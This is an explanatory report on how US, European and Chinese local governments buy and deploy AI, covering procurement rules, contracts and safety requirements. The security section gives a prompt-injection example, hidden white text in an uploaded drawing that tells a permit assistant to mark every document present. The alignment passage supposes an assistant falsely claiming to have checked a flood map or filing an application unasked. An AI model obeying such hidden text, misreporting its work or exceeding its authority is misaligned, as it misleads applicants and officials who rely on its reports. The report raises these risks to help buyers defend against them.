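# Local governments as deployers of AI and their leverage over its safety

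## Who deploys AI in government, and what counts as a safety requirement?

Subnational governments include states, counties and cities in the United States, regions and municipalities in the European Union, and provinces, cities and districts in China. They run police forces, pay benefits, answer hotlines and issue building permits, and they now use AI in all of this work. They get most of it through procurement, the formal process by which governments buy goods and services. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024). All seven cities used AI that they had bought, and five had no capacity to develop their own. The sample leaned towards large cities, which tend to have bigger technology departments, so the national share of cities that can develop their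 own AI is probably lower than two in seven.

### Developer, vendor and deployer

A homeowner in Bellevue, Washington, who wants to build a large extension must work out which permit to request and which documents to attach. In a random sample of 276 recent residential applications, 78% lacked at least one required document. In 2025 the city began testing an AI assistant that searches the building code, zoning maps and permit history and drafts answers with citations. According to the City of Bellevue's *Transforming Bellevue's Permitting System* (2026), the number of staff who use it has grown from about 40 to nearly 200, and they check its drafts before answering customers. In the next phase, the assistant will give guidance directly to applicants.

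Bellevue is the deployer here, the organisation that puts an AI system to use and decides what it is for. The vendor, the company that sells the product to the government, is a startup named Govstream.ai. It had five employees and had just raised $3.6 million in December 2025, according to GeekWire's *Seattle-area startup Govstream.ai raises $3.6M to improve city permitting processes using AI*. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or system. Govstream.ai is so small that its product almost certainly runs on a large language model built by a much larger company. GovWorx, another firm that sells AI to public agencies, tells its customers that its own product relies on the largest companies' models, because training models from scratch would cost too much and would be unlikely to produce better ones. Bellevue's published accounts of the project name the vendor but not the developer.

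Virginia Beach, a Virginia city of about 450,000 people, has a search assistant on its website, and the organizations behind it are all publicly known. Anthropic, a large AI laboratory, developed the model, Claude. Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplies Claude through its cloud, a partner firm called Allwyn installed the assistant, and the city has run it since December 2025. AWS's *City of Virginia Beach launches AI-powered search assistant* is the vendor's own publicity, but there is little reason to doubt its account of who did what. The city chose Claude for its cost, its reasoning and the team's familiarity with it, and the team could swap one model for another during testing. The ability to swap models lets a city drop one that behaves badly, but a vendor with the same ability could replace a model the city had tested with one it had not.

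The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides the roles a little differently. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the Act's definitions, defines a deployer as any body that uses an AI system under its own authority, including a public authority. A "provider" is a developer, or a firm like Govstream that builds another company's model into a product and sells it under its own name. A city can also become a provider. City of Portland staff built a prototype of a permit help-desk chatbot with Dialogflow, a Google tool, and tested it internally. A European city that did the same and then put the chatbot into service under its own name would be both provider and deployer.

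The roles matter because a contract binds only the parties who sign it. A city that signs with a vendor has no agreement with the laboratory that developed the model, so it has to make any demands about the model's behavior through the vendor.

### Who has authority over a city

U.S. states have their own authority, within the limits of the federal Constitution, and Congress can override state and local rules by federal law (preemption). Cities and counties have only the authority their state gives them. In 1906 the Pennsylvania legislature passed an act that let Pittsburgh absorb the neighbouring city of Allegheny if a majority of voters in the two cities combined agreed. Most of Allegheny's voters opposed the merger, but Pittsburgh outvoted them. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the merger in *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), reasoning that cities are subdivisions of the state and "at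 all times wholly under its legislative control".

Many states have since given their cities more freedom. The U.S. Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, a former federal body, described two competing ideas of local government. Under Dillon's Rule, cities are creatures of the state, while under home rule they have their own sphere of authority. WHYY's *What is home rule?* counts 44 states that provide for home rule charters. The City of Pittsburgh's *Home Rule Charter* lets the city do anything that state law and the constitution do not expressly forbid. Virginia is one of the six states without such a provision, so Virginia Beach must rely on powers the state has granted. Under either idea, the legislature can still bind a city that deploys AI. Starting 1 February 2027, Washington law requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with certain AI systems,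 according to MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments*, a guide for that state's local officials. Bellevue will have to determine whether the requirement covers its permit assistant.

EU law applies in the same way to a German state, which passes its own statutes, and a French municipality, which does not. The AI Act is a regulation, and under the EU treaty a regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States" (quoted in the Jean Monnet Program's teaching material on European law). It therefore applies to a town hall without any action by a national parliament. Verhoeven (2009), in *The 'Costanzo Obligation' of National Administrative Authorities*, examined a further duty that follows from this. When national law conflicts with a directly effective EU rule and no interpretation reconciles them, the administrative authority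 must itself set the national law aside. The duty, named after a dispute over a public works tender in Milan, binds municipalities as well as ministries. A city therefore cannot excuse breaking the AI Act's rules for deployers by citing a national law that required the breach.

China is a unitary state. Under its constitution, local governments at every level work under the State Council, the national cabinet, and provinces and cities carry out policy set by the central government. They have some room to experiment. Since the first special economic zones of 1980, the central government has often let a few places try a policy before deciding whether to extend it. The congresses of provinces and larger cities can also pass local regulations that do not contradict national law. Local experiments with AI usually take place in pilot zones, which are cities or districts that the central government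 authorises to try out a technology and the rules for it. The authorisation determines how far a pilot city may go, and the central government can narrow or withdraw it.

### Buyer, host and lawmaker

A local government can influence AI as a buyer, as the host of trials and as a lawmaker.

Government buying usually begins with a tender, a public invitation to bid for a contract with stated requirements, which Americans call a request for proposals (RFP). *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) also describes "sole-source" purchases, used when only one identified supplier can provide what the agency wants. Under cooperative purchasing, one government negotiates a contract that others may use without a tender of their own. Reformers have long used government purchasing for social ends, such as favouring minority-owned businesses or greener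 products, and Johnson and colleagues place current efforts on AI in that tradition.

A buyer that wants more than a promise has to decide what proof to accept. The easiest to provide is an attestation, the supplier's signed statement that it has a policy or meets a standard, with no outside check. An acceptance test is one that the product must pass before the buyer accepts it and pays. Bellevue's trial suggests what such a test could look like, although nothing in the published results ties payment to it. The partners ran the 276 old permit applications through Govstream's assistant and estimated that its prompts would have raised the share arriving complete from 22% to 67%. No applicant submitted anything during the trial, Govstream wrote up the results itself, and the exercise measured only whether the assistant asked for the right documents.

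As hosts, governments let companies try systems on their territory. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, often with some rules relaxed. Under the AI Act's version, the company and the authority first agree a written plan. In Government Technology's *AI Smart Assistant Gets to Work in City Development Services*, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian uses the term more loosely. He urges local officials to start small and practise "sandboxing", by which he means trying a system in one department to see how it behaves. Bellevue ran this kind of informal trial as a customer, with no regulator supervising the company.

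Lawmaking is the most direct of these powers and often the most open to legal challenge. A state legislature or city council can write rules for its own agencies or for companies that do business in its territory. Rules for companies are the ones that run into preemption and the constitutional limits on state regulation of commerce. A US state that is only buying escapes some of those limits under the market participant doctrine, which is one reason reformers look to purchasing.

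### Misuse, security and alignment

A safety requirement here means any demand about misuse, security or alignment that a government places on an AI system or its supplier. All three problems can arise even in a system as ordinary as a permit assistant.

Misuse is harm that a person does with the system. The language model behind a permit assistant can discuss far more than permits, and a member of the public may ask it for help with a fraud or an attack. A city could require the vendor to block requests that have nothing to do with permitting, log attempts to get help with a crime, and report them to the city within a fixed number of days. Virginia Beach already uses an Amazon filter to keep its assistant on topic and logs every exchange, although the stated purpose of the log is to refine the assistant.

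A security requirement is a demand that the system, its data and its connections resist attack. Everett, another city in Washington, agreed in July 2026 to pay Govstream $460,000 under a two-year contract. The City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026) requires the firm to run penetration tests, which are simulated break-ins, within the sixty days before the term starts and regularly after that, and to give the city reasonable evidence of them on request. The clause lists firewalls, routers, web servers and other internet-facing assets as targets. Any online software needs that kind of test, but an AI assistant can also be attacked through what it reads. Govstream's design for Bellevue lets applicants upload their plans and has the assistant score them for completeness. An applicant could hide a line of white text in a drawing that instructs the assistant to count every document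 as present, an attack engineers call prompt injection. To cover it, a city would have to ask the vendor to test the assistant before launch on plans with hidden instructions and to disclose how often the assistant followed them.

Alignment concerns what the AI does when nobody is attacking it or asking it for anything improper. An alignment requirement is that the AI pursue what its users and operators intend, without deceiving them or exceeding its authority. A wrong answer caused by an outdated zoning map is an ordinary error, but it is an alignment failure if the assistant tells an applicant that it checked the flood map when it did not, or files an application that the applicant only wanted to draft. The false report is also harder to catch, since it looks just like a true one. A city could require that the assistant never claim to have taken a step that is missing from its logs, and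 that it change no permit record without a named employee's approval.

The City of Bellevue's *Innovation Partnership with Govstream.ai* promises that every answer will link to its source and that human reviewers will keep final authority. These promises are the closest Bellevue comes to a safety requirement. Both are sensible, but they rely on the reader to notice errors and require nothing of the model. In the first phase, the reader is a trained employee. Once the assistant talks to applicants directly, the readers will include homeowners who use it because they find the code hard to read, and who are less likely to notice a mistake.

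Most existing local rules on AI address older public-sector concerns about bias, privacy and due process (a person's right to notice of a decision and a fair chance to contest it). These concerns came first for good reason. Johnson and colleagues point to criticism of biased predictive policing, child-welfare risk scores with doubtful validity, and face-recognition systems that matched the wrong person. *Government Use of AI*, a tracker from the law school of Washington University in St. Louis (WashU Law), lists 22 laws and orders in 16 US states. Connecticut forbids its agencies to use AI that causes unlawful discrimination and requires privacy terms in state contracts. New York agencies must assess a system's impact before using it and may not automate decisions about public benefits without human oversight. California agencies must assess risks before deployment and submit contracts for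 generative AI for review. Only one title on the list, Kansas's "AI Platforms of Concern", suggests a focus on security, and none suggests a focus on alignment. Titles are a crude guide, since a broad risk assessment could cover either. But WashU Law also observes that many of the bills in this field are non-binding and provide only for reports, pilot projects or task-force recommendations.

City policies have a similar emphasis. Bellevue's *AI Policy* commits the city to evaluate systems for bias, protect privacy and security, and weigh the environmental impact of AI. Some older rules would also help with newer problems they weren't written to address. For example, an official who must review a benefits decision to ensure due process may also notice that an AI system has misreported its own work.

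In 2024, Polsky and Doty described a division of labour in which national governments lead on catastrophic risk and local governments lead on everyday encounters with AI. Where the national government has not acted, this leaves a gap, and it is unclear whether local buyers can secure by contract what no national law demands. Polsky and Doty are hopeful, arguing that technology companies do not want to sell different versions of a product in Los Angeles and San Francisco, so buyers who agree on common terms could change the product for everyone. Doty worked on AI for the city of San José at the time. Their argument is a forecast, and they cite no developer that had changed a model to suit a city. They also report that when an agency comparing translation software asked a vendor how accurate its product was, the vendor replied that the figure was proprietary.

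## How much AI do cities, states and provinces deploy?

Polsky and Doty hope that cities could change an AI product by agreeing on common terms, which assumes that local governments are important customers. They are the largest part of government. Most public employees in the United States work below the national level, and most government buying across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, also takes place below that level. But the official statistics don't count AI, and the surveys that do are patchy.

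### Who spends the money and employs the staff

US state and local governments employed 20.3 million people in March 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Survey of Public Employment & Payroll Summary Report* (2026). Of these, 14.7 million worked for local governments and 5.7 million for states. The federal government had about three million civilian employees, counting the Postal Service, so nearly nine in ten civilian government workers worked for a state or local government.

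The closest figures for Europe cover the OECD, 22 of whose members are in the EU. The OECD's *Size of public procurement* puts the subnational share of members' procurement spending at 62.5% in 2023, up from 61.3% in 2021. Regional and local governments also account for more than 60% of public spending on staff, according to the OECD, but they made only 37% of all public expenditure in 2021, largely because national governments and social security funds pay most pensions. The shares differ widely between federations such as Germany and centralised states such as Ireland.

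In China, local governments accounted for 85% of general public budget spending in 2025, or 24.4 trillion yuan against the central government's 4.3 trillion, according to the Ministry of Finance's draft annual budget report, *关于2025年中央和地方预算执行情况与2026年中央和地方预算草案的报告* (2026). Local governments are less independent than this share suggests, because the central government transferred 10.2 trillion yuan to them that year, enough to cover about 42% of their spending. The share also covers all spending, including salaries and subsidies, so it can't be compared with the OECD's procurement figure. China's government procurement came to nearly 3.38 trillion yuan in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China's government procurement tops 3.3 trln yuan in 2024* (2025), which doesn't separate central from local buyers.

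These shares indicate who has the opportunity to deploy AI, but they are weak evidence of who has done so. Health, including medicines and hospital supplies, accounted for 29.7% of procurement on average across the OECD in 2023. Engineering works made up 41% of China's procurement. A city may spend more on rebuilding one bridge than on all the AI contracts it ever signs. Staff numbers are a somewhat better guide because vendors sell most office AI by the seat, but many of the 20.3 million Americans on state and local payrolls drive buses or guard prisons and would have little use for office AI.

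### The work that local governments do

The stronger argument for treating local governments as important deployers is the kind of work they do. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Survey of Public Employment & Payroll*, schools employ the most state and local staff, followed by higher education, hospitals, police and corrections. Most of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies are local. States and counties decide who qualifies for food assistance and for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, although federal law sets many of the criteria. Cities and counties issue building permits, time traffic signals and answer 911 emergency calls and 311 complaint lines. Software that flags an American family's food assistance claim as suspicious almost certainly belongs to a state or county, or to its vendor.

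In Europe, the division of work between national and local government varies by country. Germany's states run most policing and all the public schools, while France's national government employs most of its police officers and teachers. Dutch municipalities decide claims for social assistance. In China, cities run the 12345 hotline for complaints and enquiries, and many local governments connected their services to DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, within weeks of its becoming widely known in early 2025. National governments everywhere also have high-stakes systems, above all in border control, taxation and intelligence.

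AI has reached much of this local work. The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO, 2026), which represents the officials who run US state governments' technology, lists the fields in which states have AI in production, from tourism and agriculture to tax, transportation, human services and law enforcement. The *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) by Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments improve their services, found that many states confine AI to narrow uses such as fraud detection, document processing and customer service chat. Fraud detection needs the closest attention because a false alarm can stop a household's income.

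### What surveys and inventories count

Nobody has a complete count of the AI systems that local governments use. US federal agencies have published inventories of their AI uses since a 2020 executive order required it, and the combined list for 2024 included more than 1,700. No equivalent exists for the fifty states together or for the country's roughly 90,000 local governments.

The most quoted figures come from NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025), which polled chief information officers (CIOs). According to Smart Cities Dive, 82% of them said their employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53% the year before. That is a share of CIOs, not employees, and a CIO who knows of a few dozen users can truthfully say yes. In the same survey, 90% of CIOs reported pilot projects, but only 25% had dedicated funding for AI.

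Workers themselves report much less use. NASCIO's *New Report Reveals How GenAI Can Elevate Citizen Experience in State Government* describes another study, which surveyed 48 state CIOs and 300 US government workers. Of the workers, 28% said they used AI tools and 32% felt encouraged to. If the 28% held for everyone on state and local payrolls, nearly six million people would be using AI tools. This is a crude extrapolation because the sample is small and may include federal staff, and teachers and prison officers may use AI at quite different rates from office workers. According to Government Technology, only 6% of the CIOs, or three of the 48, reported mature, scaled use in their states.

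Code for America reached a similar judgement in April 2026. Nearly every state had launched a pilot, but only a small group had built AI into the work of several agencies, and states were weakest at measuring whether it helped. Although the surveys can't provide a total, they consistently show that many governments use AI but few use it extensively.

Inventories should measure AI use better than polls, since they list actual systems. McCullough's *Where Are States Using AI?* cites a 2024 survey by an association of state technology directors, in which 67% of responding states had completed an inventory of their AI applications. Eight states, including California and New York, did not respond, so the figure amounts to about 28 of the 50 states. Completed inventories can also be wrong. In 2025, California's inventory showed no high-risk automated systems in state use, although some agencies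 were using them.

City registers are an imperfect measure of deployment because they count each AI system once, however many people it affects. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers in 2020, and Amsterdam's first entries included automated parking control and a model for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, has instead collected state contracts for AI, which captures purchases but misses tools obtained without a contract.

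Better counts would require staff to carry them out. *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (StateScoop, November 2026) reports NASCIO's finding that states are rapidly creating posts for AI leaders, many of whom lack staff, funding and authority. Such an official can send agencies a questionnaire but can hardly check the answers. AI also arrives as new features in software that agencies already own, and they may not think of these as new systems.

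Data from outside the United States are even more limited. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, found that 74% of government CIOs in other countries had deployed AI or planned to within twelve months. The figure was 49% for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. These percentages combine plans with deployments and cover government as a whole, so they don't show whether European cities are ahead of their national ministries in deploying AI.

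### Statewide assistants

Some states have moved beyond pilots by buying a general AI assistant for office staff across many agencies. Most prominently, California announced an agreement with Anthropic on 29 June 2026 under which any state agency can buy Claude at half price per seat, with free training and technical help from the company. Cities and counties can get the same discount. Staff will use Claude to draft and summarise documents and to analyse information, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026).

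Several departments were already using Claude. The Department of Motor Vehicles uses it to improve customer service and shorten waits. The Department of Health Care Services, the largest Medicaid agency in the country, uses it for internal work. The state's technology and emergency services departments use it to find and patch flaws in state software.

It is unknown how many people will use Claude under California's new agreement with Anthropic. The state's civil service has more than 200,000 members, but the announcement gives no number of seats, and each agency decides whether to buy them. Maxwell (2026) points out in *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* that the state also released no estimate of costs or savings. Some of the purchases will replace older ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* includes a prediction, first reported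 by Politico, that "a lot of departments are going to switch their usage to this contract".

The agreement is part of a wider purchasing scheme that may matter more in the long run. On the day of the announcement, the state opened shared contracts for what it calls low-risk general office productivity tools. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026) invites state and local bodies to buy directly under terms the state has already negotiated. This cooperative purchasing lets a small county with no AI specialist buy the same product as a large state department.

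The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* requires departments under the governor's authority to complete a risk assessment before they buy. A department that rates its own use as low-risk keeps the form on file for future audits instead of submitting it. For a moderate or high-risk use, it must submit the form and wait for the technology department's review, and a high-risk use also requires a consultation. Local governments, and state bodies outside the governor's authority, are only "encouraged" to assess the risks themselves. A county can therefore give its welfare caseworkers Claude without any assessment, unless its own rules require one.

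Rating a general assistant by its intended use has a further problem. A chatbot meant for summarising memos will also summarise a family's benefits file if a caseworker pastes it in. The form records the intended use, and only the department would know if staff started using the tool differently.

Maryland has a comparable agreement with Anthropic, aimed at more consequential work. *Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership*, from the governor's office, says that engineers from Percepta, a firm that helps organisations adopt AI, will work with state teams to speed up benefits and housing permits. Claude will go to "a portion of the state workforce", which could be almost any number of people. Pennsylvania reported that only 175 employees had taken part in its trial of ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, by the time the trial ended in early 2025. A state can therefore truthfully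 announce that it has adopted an assistant when only a few hundred people use it.

### Bigger customers, and tools that nobody bought

Local governments are modest customers compared with the whole economy. Private employers in the United States have more than 130 million workers, over six times as many as state and local governments. Across the OECD, public procurement came to 12.7% of GDP in 2023, and subnational governments' part of that was about 8% of GDP. In China, enterprises owned by the central government bought more than 18 trillion yuan of works, goods and services in 2024, according to a trade federation's report summarised in Huanqiu's *2024年全国公共采购向“绿”而行 以“数”为媒构建高质量发展新引擎*. That is over five times the procurement of all Chinese government bodies together.

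Local buying is also scattered. The United States has 14.7 million local government employees, including part-time staff, spread across about 90,000 local governments, an average of around 160 each. Los Angeles and New York are far larger, but most of the others would be small accounts for a developer that sells to multinational companies.

A national government can bring much more money to a single negotiation. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That maximum is more than 400 times the $460,000 value of Everett's two-year agreement with Govstream. The department may spend less than the maximum, but developers will design for a customer of that size long before they design for Everett.

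National governments can also restrict which AI models are available to buy. In June 2026, the month of California's agreement, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most capable models on national security grounds, then partly restored it for selected US organisations, according to a Reuters report that Maxwell cites. The order did not stop California's agreement, but a state that relies on one developer's models could lose access to them if the federal government restricts them.

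NASCIO's list of challenges includes "shadow GenAI use by employees", meaning staff who use AI without their employer's approval, often through a free or personal account. Some of the 28% of workers who use AI must be doing this, but the survey figures do not separate them from colleagues with official accounts. The difference matters for local leverage because when a clerk pastes a complaint letter into a personal chatbot account, the only agreement is between the clerk and the developer, and the city has no clause to enforce. One good argument for statewide assistants is that they may bring such use under a contract, where the government can at least set terms and see logs.

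Companies deploy far more AI than local governments do, and the biggest single public customers are in national governments. But states, cities and provinces have most of the government staff in the United States and do most of the general-budget spending in China. They also run many of the services in which an AI error affects a particular person, such as policing and welfare. The evidence supports calling them the main public deployers of AI in those services, at least in the United States, while in Europe this varies by country. It doesn't show that they use most of government's AI, because nobody has counted it.

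## How do US cities and states buy AI, and what do their contracts require?

US cities buy AI under the same rules they use to buy pencils and school buses. These rules, most of them decades old, are meant to keep purchases honest and efficient. Johnson and colleagues found from interviews in seven cities that the rules largely determine which AI a city gets and which of its staff have a say. An earlier version of the study, *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), reported that three of the seven cities had changed how they buy AI, while the other four assessed it much like any other software.

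*Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide for local officials by the same research team, explains why ordinary software review is a poor fit for AI. Programmers write the rules of conventional software by hand, so a reviewer can reasonably assume that it does what its makers intended, apart from bugs. A machine-learning model learns its rules from data, and even its developers can't fully predict what it will do. It is also vulnerable to new kinds of attack, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A reviewer who checks only for data breaches and compatibility with the city's other systems would miss both problems.

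### From a stated need to a signed contract

A competitive purchase tends to follow six steps, although some cities skip some of them. First, a department identifies a need, such as a housing office's need to answer tenants' questions outside working hours. Safety is easiest to address at this stage, because nobody has committed to a product and the department can still decide that the job doesn't suit AI. Some cities assess the risks at this stage from a short statement of purpose. Others wait until they are considering a particular system, since some of their questions concern its performance.

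The city then publishes its requirements, usually in a request for proposals (RFP), and vendors reply with detailed proposals. Anything the city wants to know about the model belongs in the RFP, because Johnson and colleagues heard of several vendors that disclosed basic facts about their AI only when a city asked. One city's team bought a chatbot without ever discussing with the vendor that the chatbot might give false answers. When the researchers asked about the risks of AI, many employees named data security and privacy, which they would also consider for ordinary software, but far fewer mentioned accuracy or resistance to attack.

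Next, employees score the proposals. A procurement specialist showed the researchers a past IT purchase in which ten colleagues gave each vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The scorers then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. Unless a safety requirement carries points or failing it rules a vendor out, a vendor with a low price and a polished product can leave the safety question blank and still win.

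One city's policy required officials to make a reasonable effort to ensure that their use of AI did not break intellectual property law. A generative AI vendor said this requirement disqualified the company. Johnson and colleagues report that the city's chief technology officer then began to wonder whether the standard was too high or the technology too risky to use.

Scoring also requires someone who can judge the answers. A privacy manager said her department asked vendors for their R-squared value, a measure of how closely a model's predictions match the data, and then didn't know what value was good. Vendors usually test their products on their own private data, so a city can't compare one vendor's figure with another's.

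The city and the winning vendor then negotiate a contract, which turns promises in the vendor's proposal into obligations the city can enforce. Both sides usually start from templates their lawyers have written. All seven cities had their own template for IT purchases, with terms such as minimum data security standards. The contract also settles who pays when something goes wrong, for instance if a resident sues the city because the AI was biased. Some terms give cities very little. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to only five support calls.

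In some cities, the council must also approve every contract by passing legislation, while other cities require no vote. A vote gives residents a chance to object in public, although by then staff have already chosen a vendor.

Staff can use most commercial systems on real work only after their government signs a contract. Several employees told Johnson and colleagues that, after an AI system caused harm, they regretted how they had negotiated its contract, and contracts were seldom open to renegotiation. Some cities avoid the problem with short trial contracts. Others invite vendors to a "hackathon", where staff and vendors try out ideas together, and classify it as a request for information so that it fits within purchasing law. A trial of this kind is probably an ordinary city's best chance to run its own safety tests before it commits money.

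Vendors often supplied no evaluations of their systems after deployment. One city that had bought a gunshot detector got neither results nor advice on how to measure them, so its staff created their own metrics. Four of the interviewees had evaluated products themselves, while seven thought vendors should do the monitoring and audits. Most cities with privacy staff had between two and five people to review every technology purchase, which supports giving vendors the work, but vendors have little reason to look hard for failures in their own products.

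A buyer who finds a fault in an AI system may not be able to fix it. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada, to simulate a common situation. A college has bought software that predicts which students will drop out, and it can adjust the scores but can't change the model. The six adjustments tested moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the disparities, and two of them favoured groups that were already better off. A study of one Canadian college is limited evidence about US cities, but a city that buys a closed model can't change it either.

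### Purchases that skip the review

Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities acquire most of their AI without a formal competition. They based "most" on interviews rather than a count of purchases, but it is plausible because there are many faster ways around the six steps, and nearly all of them are legal. One employee who had already settled on the "best partner" saw no reason to spend months on an RFP.

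The simplest way for a city to buy AI is through a small purchase. Local rules let employees spend up to a set sum at their own discretion, often on a city purchasing card. A procurement director explained that the thresholds exist to sort purchases by risk, on the assumption that the riskiest projects cost the most. That assumption makes sense for buildings and buses but fails for AI, because a caseworker can paste a family's medical history into a tool that costs a few dollars a month. One city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. A chief data officer told Johnson and colleagues that their city subscribes to "a mountain of stuff on our credit cards". Cities accept the vendor's standard terms for these purchases, so they have no chance to negotiate safety requirements. One city's technology department could find out about small purchases only afterwards, from the financial records.

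Free tools leave even less of a record. An employee in the same city began using a free transcription service that collected data from people who had not consented. The data could have included residents' personal information, and the vendor could have used it to improve its models.

Companies also give AI away. In 2018 the public learned that police in New Orleans had been using software from Palantir, a data analysis company, to predict where to send officers. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) explains that Palantir had donated the software. Because the city paid nothing, its usual checks, including council debate and approval, did not apply. Key officials and council members did not know about the partnership.

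Cities also get AI through existing contracts, when vendors switch on new features in office suites and other products, often without telling them. An official whose city has contracts for "thousands of applications and platforms" said none of its standard terms required vendors to announce a new AI feature. Some vendors refused to let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker, but others could not disable AI features in software they depended on every day.

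AI can be part of a purchase that has nothing to do with technology. One city hired a firm to rate its streets to help decide where to spend construction money. An employee later discovered that the firm was using its own AI model to assign the ratings. Nobody had reviewed the model because the contract was for a professional service.

Cooperative contracts do go through competition and negotiation, but another government handles both. A city that adopts the finished contract, which officials call piggybacking, saves time and gets a lower price. A chief information officer said that cities are "very heavily incentivised" to use state contracts, partly because the state has already dealt with compliance. Cities often adopt these contracts unchanged, so they inherit anything the first government left out. But if that government negotiated a strong safety requirement, every city that joins benefits,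 including those with nobody on staff who would have thought to ask for it.

### What the contracts contain

Interviews with employees show how cities negotiate, but contracts are better evidence of what governments obtain. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, sorts 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in Utah, California and Florida. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, while 5.3% covered transparency (such as audit rights and reporting duties), 3.0% covered cybersecurity, and 2.4% covered fairness and accountability.

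About 113 of the 3,771 provisions (3 per cent) cover cybersecurity. Even if each were in a different contract, roughly 100 of the 215 contracts would have no cybersecurity provision. Some contracts probably have several, so more than half may have none.

A count of provisions is a crude measure of protection, because a single clause that holds the vendor to a state's whole security standard is worth more than ten minor ones but still counts as one. Some of the boilerplate also matters for safety, such as the indemnification clauses that determine who pays for harm. But these caveats are unlikely to fully explain the small numbers. None of the subjects that Kim and Kesari report corresponds to alignment. A clause against an assistant misreporting its own work, if any of the contracts has one, would probably fall under transparency or accountability.

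Much of this language spreads through cooperative purchasing. By 2023, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that collects state AI contracts, had found 621 of them across all 50 states. More than four in five came through ValuePoint, the cooperative programme of the National Association of State Procurement Officials (NASPO). The true share could be lower, because contracts in a national programme may be easier to find than those a single agency signed alone. In ValuePoint, one "lead state" holds the competition and negotiates the main contract, which other states can then join. Utah has been the lead state for many of these agreements, so its contracts matter well beyond Utah. Joining states usually sign their own addendum, in which they could ask for more, but a state that joined to save effort has little reason to reopen the negotiation.

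The EPIC contracts also last seven years on average, and some run for a decade or more. A seven-year contract signed in early 2020 will expire in early 2027, though it was written more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Kim and Kesari argue that a government loses most of its leverage when it signs, because changing the core terms later is expensive and legally complicated. The next real opportunity to change them is at renewal. Kim and Kesari recommend shorter contracts, which a state would renew only if the system had passed its tests.

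Long contracts have advantages. A vendor that expects seven years of income can offer a lower price, and retraining thousands of staff every two years would cost more than many safety clauses are worth. A long contract with a scheduled renegotiation of the AI terms would keep most of these advantages.

### Michigan's fraud detector

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency hired Fast Enterprises to build and run the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which was used in part to detect fraud in claims for unemployment benefits. Between 2013 and 2015, the system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

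Secondary accounts differ on the exact figures. Kim and Kesari alone put the price of the contract at both $47 million and $52 million, and the number of people falsely accused at both more than 34,000 and 40,000. They also give the system a false-positive rate of 93%, meaning that about 93 of every 100 fraud findings were wrong. The state later paid $20 million to settle a class action.

According to Kim and Kesari, the contract had no meaningful provisions for algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits. An acceptance test could have been simple, with no need to see the model or understand its mathematics. If 93% of findings are wrong, an experienced caseworker who checked 20 at random would expect to find 18 or 19 mistakes. The agency could have run the system on old claims that staff had already settled, much as Bellevue did with its 276 old permit applications,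 and withheld payment until the results were acceptable.

A scheduled test tied to payment would have obliged the agency to look at the error rate before the accusations went out. But a better contract would not have been enough by itself. The agency, as the deployer, was responsible for how much it relied on the system's accusations, and a right to audit helps only if somebody exercises it.

In 2022 Michigan chose a replacement from Deloitte, a consulting firm, under a larger contract projected to cost $78 million over ten years. Kim and Kesari found that this contract also lacked meaningful provisions on transparency, bias testing and independent audits. They see a wider pattern in which governments respond to a failed system by signing a longer contract with a better-known vendor. That would be understandable, since a well-known vendor is easier to defend to a legislature than test results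 are. But Michigan is their only example, so it is hard to know how common the pattern is.

Arkansas could not explain the details of a model it used to determine Medicaid benefits. An Idaho agency refused to disclose the formula it used to allocate benefits, saying the formula was the vendor's trade secret.

### What vendors disclose

Governments can't write good tests for a system they know nothing about, so reformers have put much of their effort into disclosure. The best-known disclosure form is the AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as training data, testing and intended use. The GovAI Coalition publishes it. San José started this network of state and local governments in 2023, partly to pool their bargaining power. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used the sheet. Kim and Kesari want states to require a completed sheet for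 every AI contract and renewal.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 of the sheets vendors had completed and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored the answers on the sheets from 1 to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

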